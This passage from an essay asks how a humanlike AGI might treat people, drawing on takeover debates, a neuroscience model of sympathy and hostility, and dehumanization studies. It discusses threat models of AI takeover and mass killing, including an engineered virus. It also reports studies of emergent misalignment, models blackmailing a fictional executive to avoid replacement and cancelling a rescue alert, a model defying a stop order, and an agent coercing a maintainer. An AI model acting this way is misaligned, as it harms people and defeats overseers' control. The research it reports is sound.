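The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources assumes that an AI with a slight concern for people would spend a slight share of its resources on them. In the comments on Greenblatt's notes, one reader called this a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. An AI choosing between a living Earth and one more galaxy might likewise choose the galaxy every time, even if it cared slightly about the Earth.

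Suppose the AGI in the worked example discovers that the universe holds a thousand times more resources than it thought. The total is then worth $1 quadrillion, and a month's delay costs $1 million instead of $1,000. If the AGI had set aside two billionths of its resources for people, it would now pay up to $2 million and would still spare them. If it valued their survival at a fixed $2,000, it would let them die.

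Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that sets aside a share, which he considered a fairly natural way to care about people. He wrote that even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no such scruple, since it would have no reason to favour the beings already using it.

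Several readers doubted that a superintelligence would set aside shares in this way. Human sympathy does not grow in proportion to the stakes, and one reader thought this was a quirk that a more capable mind would be unlikely to share. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about what real AIs would do with such wealth, and people have never had to choose between a galaxy and a planet. The disagreement is especially relevant to a humanlike AGI, because a person who refuses to kill a neighbour for money usually does so without first working out what the neighbour is worth.

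### Whether killing people would help an AI take over

Greenblatt was unsure how many people an AI would kill to take power, and thought it could be nearly everyone or almost nobody. Leaders of coups often find it best to avoid bloodshed, and he expected the same to hold for an AI. He pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which AIs gradually gain control with people's cooperation. Killing many people early on would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AIs hardly needed to. An AI might also want to keep some people as allies for a while.

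Other commenters thought the comparison with coups was misleading, because someone who seizes a country usually wants people to govern and may need foreigners to buy its oil, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. One reader argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once robots could keep its power stations and factories running, the reader said, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

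Both sides may be right about different stages. While an AI still relied on people to run its power stations, it would damage itself by killing them. Once it was far more capable than people, it would have little to fear from them. It would have the strongest reason for mass killing in between, when it could manage without people but they could still hurt it. How long that period lasted would depend partly on how quickly AIs improved compared with how quickly anyone could build robots.

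### Whether people would fight back

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI progress, replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that an AI would probably kill either very few people or everyone. He doubted that people would be passive victims of industrial expansion. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

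This would turn careless destruction into obstacle removal, as happened with the wolves of the northern Plains. An AI would have a stronger reason to kill people than ranchers had to kill wolves, because people, unlike wolves, could plan an attack on it.

Levin also argued that societies cope with danger until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of beds, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compared the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. A superintelligence might similarly have far more power than it needed to kill everyone.

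Across all futures, including those without an AI takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AIs do take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%.

The 89% follows if the first two outcomes count as takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the middle one. Expected deaths are then 33% of humanity (29% plus 4%), which is 89% of the 37% chance of takeover. On that reading, Levin thinks AIs are very unlikely to take over and leave nearly everyone alive. Greenblatt considers this a serious possibility, which accounts for much of the difference between them.

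Levin is probably right that people would fight if they understood what was happening in time. Levin thinks they would be passive only if they lost all their power almost instantly, but they might also lose it slowly without noticing, as an AI took over armies, factories and communications in steps that they accepted or even welcomed. If they did fight, an AI that gave some weight to their lives could stop killing once they were beaten.

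The airliner comparison is weaker still, because everyone on a plane hits the ground at the same moment, while people live in thousands of places with different climates, food supplies and defences. A disaster could kill most people in one region and few in another, just as wolves survived in Canada and Alaska, where fewer people had a reason to kill them. It would kill everyone only if it was extraordinarily severe, or if the AI kept going until nobody was left.

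Levin's last argument counts against any prediction based on what an AGI would gain or lose by killing people. When present AIs defy people, he writes, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, not pursuing a careful plan. An AGI with similar faults might kill people even if it would be better off sparing them. It might also bungle an attack that a more rational AGI would have completed, so irrationality makes the outcome harder to predict but not clearly worse.

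### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried about how soon this could happen. In lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or shortly afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable.

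His account of how the conflict might begin is closer to deliberate extermination than to indifferent destruction. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Could Escape Human Control Within 3 Years, Many People Could Die* (2026), he described AIs that respond to penalties for cheating by hiding it better. Such an AI might come to see the rules, and the people who enforce them, as obstacles to its task.

In September 2026, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk of a takeover or loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. In the Toronto lectures, he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He stressed that he had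 no quantitative model or set of similar past events, and that any number was a subjective opinion.

Greenblatt's and Levin's figures are also personal judgements, and there has never been an AI takeover to check them against. Greenblatt's percentages are useful mainly because he shows how they fit together, so a reader who disagrees with one can work out what else would change. For example, a reader who thought a small motive to spare people was 15% likely instead of 85% would expect industrial expansion to kill far more people. Both he and Levin think the difference between their totals should not change what most people do about AI, since most people would regard a takeover as a disaster either way.

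Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, thinks that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction by default. In Rodriguez's summary of his view, the AIs would not hate people but could pursue their own goals better without them. In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they agreed on more than their host had expected, but still differed over how well future AIs would treat people and how much to infer from the fact that present AIs mostly seem nice.

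## How human social instincts produce care, indifference or hostility

Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on whether AIs would care about people at least slightly. In a humanlike AGI, any such care would come from drives modelled on human ones. But people with ordinary human drives have nursed strangers through illness, ploughed up the locust's valleys without thinking about the locust, and tortured wolves they had already trapped. To guess how a humanlike AGI would treat people, we need to know why humans are caring in some cases and indifferent or cruel in others.

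Steven Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, first proposed a mechanism for human social instincts in a 2024 online essay. The current version is a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The mechanism is a hypothesis about brain circuits that nobody has yet found.

### From innate drives to a friend's pain

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that genes wire in advance. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds a person's knowledge of the world from experience. The wired part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends reward signals that make eating pleasant when a person is hungry and injury unpleasant. A thought that comes just before a reward starts to seem attractive in itself. In this way people come to want things that no gene could specify, such as a particular friend's company.

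Genes cannot specify which brain cells will represent "Ahmed is upset", because a person forms that idea only after meeting Ahmed. Yet for any social instinct to work, the innately wired part of the brain has to respond to such ideas somehow.

Byrnes thinks human social instincts begin with the brainstem reacting to simple patterns, such as a face, a human voice or the way people walk. These reactions switch on a signal that means roughly "this is a person". The learning part of the brain then picks up what tends to accompany that signal, so that a letter or a memory can switch it on too. He thinks fear of spiders works the same way. The brainstem reacts to something that skitters, and later a person can be frightened just by hearing that there is a spider behind him.

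The brain next reads the other person's feelings. Everyone's brain learns to recognise its owner's pleasure and distress. Byrnes suggests that when the person detector switches on, attention briefly leaves the body's own sensations, so any feeling the brain recognises in that moment probably belongs to the other person. This reading is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. In an earlier chapter, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that cruel reactions depend on such readings as much as kind ones do. To envy a colleague, for example, someone has to notice that the colleague is happy.

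If the friend-or-enemy setting for another person is positive, his pleasure feels good to you and his suffering feels bad. If it is negative, the reverse is true, and if it is extremely negative, you want to attack him at once. Byrnes leaves open most of what determines the setting, but he suggests that good experiences, such as being fed by someone when you are hungry, push it towards "friend".

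The strength of the reaction depends on arousal, the jump in alertness you feel on noticing someone. In Byrnes's example, you may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and your boss, but you react more strongly to the boss's mood because more depends on it. Arousal therefore measures how much the other person matters to you, for better or worse. A tall stranger may make you more alert because he could beat you up.

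### Four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether the setting is "friend" or "enemy" and whether the other person is thinking about you at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward**: you want your friends to be happy and not to suffer | **Approval Reward**: you want your friends to like and admire you |
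| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward**: you want your enemies to suffer and not to be happy | **Provocation Reward**: you want to pick fights with your enemies |

In Byrnes's account, one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be admired. The wish to be admired arises because the circuit responds most strongly when someone turns to face you, makes eye contact or says hello. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so if a friend is pleased, it is usually with you, and you learn to want more of that. People who are aroused only by such direct attention would grow up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, are more like this, but he has not checked.

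Byrnes suspects that people also have an innate drive to be feared, which the table does not include. This drive would make another person's submission rewarding, so someone who has it might frighten people without hating them or wanting them to suffer.

### How sympathy fails

*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which a person with a working capacity for sympathy may feel little or none for someone who is suffering:

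- He is not thinking about the sufferer at all.
- He is thinking about the sufferer, but the person detector stays off. He may be looking at a deformity instead of a face, or may think of the other as a kind of machine.
- He sees the sufferer as an enemy, so the suffering feels good.
- The sufferer seems unimportant, which weakens sympathy without removing it.
- He thinks the sufferer is doing well.

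Inattention, a detector that doesn't activate, and low importance all lead to something like indifference. Hostility requires the setting to switch to "enemy". Someone who mistakenly thinks a friend is happy may care about him a great deal and still do nothing to help.

People also have a motive to suppress their own sympathy. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant, you can feel better by relieving it, but also by looking away or persuading yourself that the sufferer is fine, doesn't matter, isn't really like you or had it coming. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and he finds it more puzzling that they ever pay attention to someone in pain. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, because it is pleasant to imagine others admiring your compassion. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention on something they would prefer to ignore, and love may too.

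Human indifference therefore differs from the perfect indifference in Soares's argument. A man who crosses the road to avoid a beggar does so because the beggar's misery affects him, a reason that an agent without Sympathy Reward would not have.

Sympathy can be misdirected as well as absent. Byrnes mentions people who feel sorry for teddy bears, and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Sympathy can also harm the people who receive it. Someone motivated by sympathy alone would favour slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward usually prevents this, presumably because people mind being resented. An AI with sympathy but no Approval Reward might do what Soares feared and edit people into something happier.

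One person's indifference can also make others hostile. Byrnes argues that people learn to tell friends from enemies partly by watching how they behave around someone who is suffering. If Alice chats calmly with Bob while he is in trouble and then goes home, Bob's friends may come to see her as an enemy. They won't blame the millions of people who have never met Bob, even though those people didn't help him either.

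### An ant, a wolf and a stranger

Byrnes draws his model as a circuit and gives no equation, but it roughly multiplies four numbers: the person detector (0 to 1), the friend-or-enemy setting (−1 to +1), the other's importance (0 to 1) and how the other seems to feel (−10 to +10). The table below uses invented numbers. The victim's feeling is −8 in every row, so a negative result means that the suffering feels bad to the onlooker.

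| Who is suffering | Detector | Setting | Importance | Onlooker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A close friend | 1 | +0.8 | 1 | −6.4 |
| A stranger across the street | 1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| The same stranger, after he robs the onlooker's brother | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | +6.4 |
| An ant, to a man digging foundations | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| A wolf, to a rancher who has just lost calves | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1 | +3.2 |

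An ant has no human face, voice or gait, and the man with the digger is probably not looking at it anyway. His detector therefore stays at 0, and the other numbers make no difference. He could hate ants in the abstract and still feel nothing at their distress. But the detector can learn, so a child who has just seen a film about talking ants may refuse to step on one.

A wolf has a face and looks back at people, so the detector might partly respond to it, as it presumably does to dogs. Losing calves would push the setting towards "enemy" and make wolves important. The Ohio farmer who hamstrung his trapped wolves fits this description, but a rancher who laid strychnine only to protect his income fits it less well.

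The two men's reasons to kill come from different sources. A reward of zero gives nobody a reason to kill an ant, but the man digging foundations has a separate reason to dig and no sympathy strong enough to stop him. Removing someone as an obstacle or using them likewise requires a goal from outside this circuit and sympathy too weak to prevent it. The circuit itself supplies the goal of making someone suffer only when the setting is negative.

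The stranger is the least predictable of the three. He sets off the detector, but he starts near the middle of the friend-or-enemy scale and seems to matter very little. His importance rises if he looks you in the eye and asks for help, and so does your sympathy. It also rises if he threatens you, but then you may come to see him as an enemy, in which case his greater importance makes you more hostile. An agent with this circuit would therefore not become safer just by attending more to people.

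Multiplication is a simplification. Byrnes thinks, for example, that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, which may be why people sometimes run from an accident even though they would have liked to help.

### What neuroscience supports and what it leaves open

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is much surer of some parts of the model than of others. He calls the division between a learning part and a wired part "rock-solid in my mind", along with the person detector and the way it generalises. He feels fairly good about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings. He describes the circuit for compassion and spite as much more speculative and at best oversimplified, so the friend-or-enemy setting, which decides between care and hostility, is among the least certain parts of the model.

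There is good evidence that animals have hardwired circuits for social behaviour. In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues stimulated a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Human newborns turn towards simple face-like patterns, which suggests that people are born with some kind of face detector.

Rats provide some evidence that helping depends on who counts as a friend. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats could free another rat from a trap. The rats freed strangers of a strain they had lived with, but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed members of that strain and left members of their own strain in the trap. This suggests that the rats learned which strains to help from living with them.

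Byrnes admits that his circuit is not needed to explain this. A freed rat might squeak happily, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding without inferring anything about how the freed rat feels. He has also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to make an enemy suffer. Mice that attack a glove show only that they have a fixed attack behaviour.

The best human evidence for a change of sign, in which another's pain becomes pleasant, comes from Tania Singer and colleagues (2006). Sixteen men and sixteen women played a money game against actors, some of whom played unfairly, and then lay in a brain scanner while the actors received painful shocks. When an unfair player was in pain, the men showed less activity in regions associated with empathy. They also showed more activity in regions associated with reward, especially if they said they wanted revenge. The women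 showed no such clear change. The result fits a change of sign, but it cannot show that a switch in the hypothalamus was responsible.

Most researchers who study human social behaviour look at the cortex, and Byrnes complains that they neglect the hypothalamus. If the cortex is the right place to look, people may have no single friend-or-enemy setting for an engineer to copy, only many learned attitudes that resemble one. Byrnes proposes testing this by finding the brainstem cells that respond to faces, tracing which cells they connect to, and studying those one at a time. Nobody has yet found the person detector this way.

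We can also check the model against behaviour. If indifference and hostility have different causes, people should be able to become more indifferent without becoming more hostile, or the reverse.

### Harm for gain and harm that seems deserved

Many writers on atrocities say that people find it easier to hurt others once they stop seeing them as human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, suspected that this explains only some violence. In *instrumental* violence, people harm a victim to get something else. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them* gives the example of shooting someone to steal his money. In *moral* violence, people harm a victim because they think he deserves it. Someone who wants to punish a victim for what he did needs him to feel pain and understand why.

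In five online experiments with Americans, dehumanizing someone meant thinking them less able to plan, to feel sensations such as pain, or to have emotions such as love and anger.

The first experiment had 187 participants. Some said how far they approved of buying goods from sweatshops and of experimenting on animals, and then rated how much mind they saw in sweatshop workers and animals. The others did the same for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. People who saw less mind in the workers and animals approved more of harming them, with a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. For murderers and soldiers, the correlation was −0.01.

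Executions differ from sweatshops in many other ways, so in the second experiment 101 people answered questions about a single practice, military drone strikes. When the question mentioned the deaths of innocent Iraqi civilians, people who saw less mind in the civilians approved more of the strikes (−0.34). When it mentioned the deaths of ISIS terrorists, approval was not significantly related to how much mind people saw in the terrorists (0.11).

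These results are only correlations. In the third experiment, Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told that they would get $2 million, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of the participants read that the stranger was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure, while the other half read only about "a man".

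| Reason for breaking his thumb | Willingness when he was "a man" (1 to 7) | Willingness when he was John (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruited women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description of John made a difference when people stood to gain money, but almost none when they were punishing him. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.086) and calling someone "a man" hardly denies that he has a mind. In Byrnes's terms, the details about John might have made him seem more important instead of more human.

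In 2024, another team repeated one finding from Rai and colleagues' paper with 855 people, and it held up. The team tested only findings where the original researchers had reported an effect, so it didn't check the paper's other claim, that dehumanization makes no difference to moral violence.

The last two experiments reversed the question, testing whether planning to hurt someone changes how people see him. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated his mind at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who imagined no harm. This is consistent with people suppressing their sympathy when it conflicts with what they want. People who imagined pricking an evil stranger as punishment rated his mind slightly higher than those who imagined no harm, though chance could explain the difference.

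Then the researchers told participants that the stranger was asleep, which makes people see less mind in anyone. Imagining the pinprick for money no longer affected how much mind they saw in him. But people who imagined punishing the evil stranger rated his mind at 3.60, compared with 2.98 among those who didn't. They seem to have wanted him to be able to understand his punishment.

Byrnes's model would explain this last result well, since an enemy's pain is rewarding only to someone who notices it. If the model is right, people should also be less willing to punish a victim whose mind they overlook. Willingness to punish did not fall in the thumb experiment, although its vague description of "a man" may have been too mild to reduce it.

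The five experiments also don't test obstacle removal, as in the wolf bounty, so they don't show whether people more easily kill someone who is merely in the way if they see less mind in him. Sweatshop labour, animal experiments and the $2 million thumb all involve using the victim, and the Iraqi civilians died as a side effect. Killing enemy soldiers is often obstacle removal, but Rai and colleagues classed it as moral violence because they thought people felt that enemy soldiers deserved it.

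### The minds of animals people eat

Most people eat animals. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked whether meat eaters see less mind in those animals in order to feel better about eating them.

In their first study, 71 Australian students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. After excluding eight vegetarians, the researchers found that students were less willing to eat animals to which they attributed more mind (a correlation of −0.42). The researchers could not tell from this study whether people avoid eating clever animals or underrate the minds of the animals they already eat.

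In the second study, 66 meat-eating students saw a cow and a sheep, both standing in grass. They learned that one would move to another field to graze, while the other would go to an abattoir and be sold in supermarkets. They rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 out of 7 and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08, although nothing in the descriptions suggested that the latter animal was less intelligent or felt less pain.

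*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated both studies with 959 meat eaters. The correlation in the first study was almost the same, at −0.45. The effect in the second was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, down from 0.40 in the original. Both versions of the second study presented the grazing animal first, so participants may have rated the other animal lower partly because they were getting bored or using the scale differently.

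Even if the whole effect is real, it is small. People who had just read about the abattoir still rated the animal's mind at more than half of the maximum, so it is unlikely that they needed to believe cows feel nothing in order to eat them. In a third study, Bastian and colleagues found that people who expected to eat meat shortly attributed less mind to animals, and that this reduced their discomfort. The finding supports Byrnes's idea that feeling sympathy gives people a reason to reduce it. It also suggests that denying minds may sometimes result from a harmful practice and help it continue, without having caused it.

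The history of bison and wolves is a poor test of this, because hardly anyone recorded how much they thought the animals could feel. But ranchers who called wolves murderers credited them with more of a mind than wolves have.

### Jews in Nazi propaganda

Experiments with pins and supermarkets study situations very different from mass killing. Writers often describe dehumanization as a step towards genocide, but Landry, Orr and Mere noted in *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022) that hardly anyone had measured it in that context, and that some researchers thought its role was exaggerated.

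Researchers studied how Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described Jewish minds. According to J. Weekly, they used software to analyse English translations from an archive that Randall Bytwerk maintains at Calvin University in Michigan. They distinguished *experience* (feelings and sensations) from *agency* (planning and intention).

Landry and colleagues found that, in the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied that Jews had the capacity for basic human experience. A 1939 book, for example, compared Jews to weeds and a pestilence. The finding fits the idea that propaganda weakened moral concern before the killing began. But after the Holocaust began, propagandists attributed more agency to Jews. Landry and colleagues suggest that this may have been a kind of demonization that presented Jews as highly capable planners with a subhuman moral character.

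In Byrnes's model, the earlier language would tend to produce indifference by suppressing the person detector or hiding the victims' distress. The later language would make Jews seem important and hostile. A reader who believed both might feel no sympathy for Jews and also want to fight them.

The two kinds of language may have affected different people. Rai and colleagues had already suggested that comparing Jews to rats mainly reduced the German public's sympathy for them, and did less to increase Nazi officials' hatred of them. An extermination campaign needs people who want the killing, but it needs many more who will do supporting work, such as driving the trains, without questioning it.

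The findings do not fit the model perfectly. Someone who enjoys an enemy's suffering must believe that the enemy can suffer, but the later increase was in attributed agency, not experience. Guards who humiliated their prisoners evidently knew that the prisoners could feel it, regardless of the propaganda. Propaganda is better evidence of what propagandists wanted readers to believe than of what the killers felt.

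The data are also incomplete. Landry told Newsweek (2022) that much of the material was lost in the war and even more remains untranslated. The biggest gap covers 1927 to 1933, before the Nazis controlled the German press, and it makes changes in their language harder to measure. Since the language and the persecution became more extreme over the same years, comparing dates cannot show that one caused the other. The meat studies suggest that each could have influenced the other.

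### Could it just be dislike?

Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, doubts that dehumanization explains much violence. In a 2021 article, she pointed out that people compare their friends and heroes, as well as their enemies, to animals. Propagandists also accuse their victims of treachery and spite, which are human failings. People who call an enemy both a rat and a traitor may be choosing the worst insults they know.

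She also objects to how psychologists measure dehumanization. They often ask people whether a group has traits that set humans apart from animals or machines, such as refinement, rationality or warmth. Because these are all good traits, people who dislike a group will give it low scores, and the researcher may then report that they see the group as less than human.

In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) tested this with criminals. They first repeated the usual method by asking 100 people to read about five violent crimes and rate each criminal's traits and how harsh the punishment should be. As in earlier research, people who denied the criminals uniquely human traits wanted harsher punishment. That denial accounted for about 27% of the variation in harshness, and ratings of traits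 that separate people from machines accounted for 21%.

Then they added undesirable human traits, such as arrogance and bitterness. If dehumanization explained the desire for harsh punishment, people who wanted it should have denied that the criminals had these traits too. In further studies, some of which varied the description of the criminal and asked about parole, how desirable the traits were explained people's decisions better than how human they were. People who wanted harsh punishment thought the criminals were bad human beings.

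The objection is weaker against Rai and colleagues, who counted anger and hatred as human capacities alongside love and compassion. People who approved of sweatshops and animal experiments attributed less love to the victims, but also less anger and hatred. Mere dislike would probably have led them to attribute more anger and hatred. Dislike is harder to rule out in the answers about Iraqi civilians, because the strongest correlations there were with the capacity for sensations and for love and compassion that people attributed to the civilians.

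Defenders of the dehumanization account have replied to Over in different ways. Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Nick Haslam argued that people can see others as less human by degrees, without literally mistaking them for animals. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* finds this monstrous image in European colonists' attitudes to indigenous peoples, in Nazi propaganda and in what militant Buddhists said about the Rohingya of Myanmar. *The Significance of Dehumanization* argues that we can understand dehumanization's role under the Nazis only as part of their racist ideology, which also justified German privilege.

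Smith's answer explains why a propagandist would call someone both a pest and a conspirator, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if both human and subhuman descriptions count as dehumanization, it is difficult to say what evidence would weigh against it. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) instead defended a narrow definition in *Reply to Fincher et al*, after critics led by Fincher objected that it was too narrow. They said that their critics agreed with them on the main point, that seeing less mind in victims makes people apathetic enough to harm them for gain.

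Over's results are also easier to reconcile with those of Rai and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest. Rai and colleagues would class punishing a criminal as moral violence, so they too would expect people to punish criminals without denying that criminals have minds. Participants in Brennan and colleagues' studies had nothing to gain from a longer sentence, so those studies do not test whether people overlook a victim's mind when they benefit from harming him.

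## Hostile, goal-driven and careless harm in present AI models

Nobody has built a humanlike AGI, so nobody can check whether it would come to hate people as ranchers came to hate wolves. The most capable AI systems today are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Some of these models have written that AI should enslave humans. Others have blackmailed fictional employees who were about to replace them, and others have broken into real companies' computers during a test. These look like examples of hostility, obstacle removal and carelessness, respectively, though some fit less well on closer inspection.

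### Malice from bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports an unintended effect as well: the model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

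The researchers who named *emergent misalignment* discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

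That advice is terrible, but it does not express hatred of anyone. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promoted anything illegal or unethical. Only three of their 44 test questions asked for the model's opinions on humans, another five concerned power, and ten were about health. The published rates of emergent misalignment therefore combine hostility towards people with other bad behaviour, and the rate of hostility alone could be much lower.

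Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, whereas models trained on good advice in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

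### The malicious character

The leading explanation is that the models had taken on a malicious character. A language model learns from its training text to write as many kinds of people, including nurses, lawyers and villains in novels. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. If further training examples show the assistant secretly adding flaws to a customer's code, this training may lead the model to write the assistant as a character who wants to harm the customer, and to answer other questions as that character would.

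Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. They also trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers. Before answering, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy persona".

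Vetter and colleagues found similar features in other models. By strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, they made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. They searched a million web documents for the text that activated such features most, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues think the question-and-answer form or the AI's phrasing plays an important part.

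A malicious persona is probably part of the cause, but suppressing it does not reliably remove the harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a persona pattern throughout one kind of fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 4.4%. But in another kind of fine-tuning, which adjusted the whole model, steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct.

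### Blackmail to avoid replacement

A 2025 study by Anthropic looks more like the wolf bounty. Anthropic put models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic tested 16 models and concluded, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that models from every developer did harm in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

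Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that the study also included scenarios about corporate espionage and murder. In the murder scenario, an executive was dying in a server room, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

This is obstacle removal by the tests in the four-row table. The models harmed the executive because of what he was about to do. They almost never harmed anyone in control runs, where nobody planned to replace them and their goals didn't conflict with anyone else's. Nothing suggests that they would still have tried to harm the executive if he had changed his mind.

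The setting was highly artificial. In a related test of Claude Opus 4 before its release, Anthropic deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. A model might also suspect that a scenario was invented if its inbox contained both a threat and the ideal means of countering it. In one version of the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it said it was being tested. Recognizing the scenario as a test therefore does not fully explain the blackmail, although what a model says it believes is uncertain evidence.

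Anthropic later blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That source is much like the one behind emergent misalignment. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by writing training stories in which AI characters face similar dilemmas, refuse to do harm and explain why. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. If Anthropic is right, the models may have blackmailed the executive partly in imitation of the evil AIs in that text, and only partly to keep running.

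A model can score zero on a well-known test for harmful behavior and still misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 and found several, though they warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce them. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working for the fictional founder of a failing company and discovered that he was misleading his investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but it warned the investors anyway. If the model had a motive, it looks more like concern for the investors than hostility to the founder.

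A case outside the laboratory resembled the blackmail more closely. The maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent tried to coerce him into reversing the decision by publishing a personal attack on him.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

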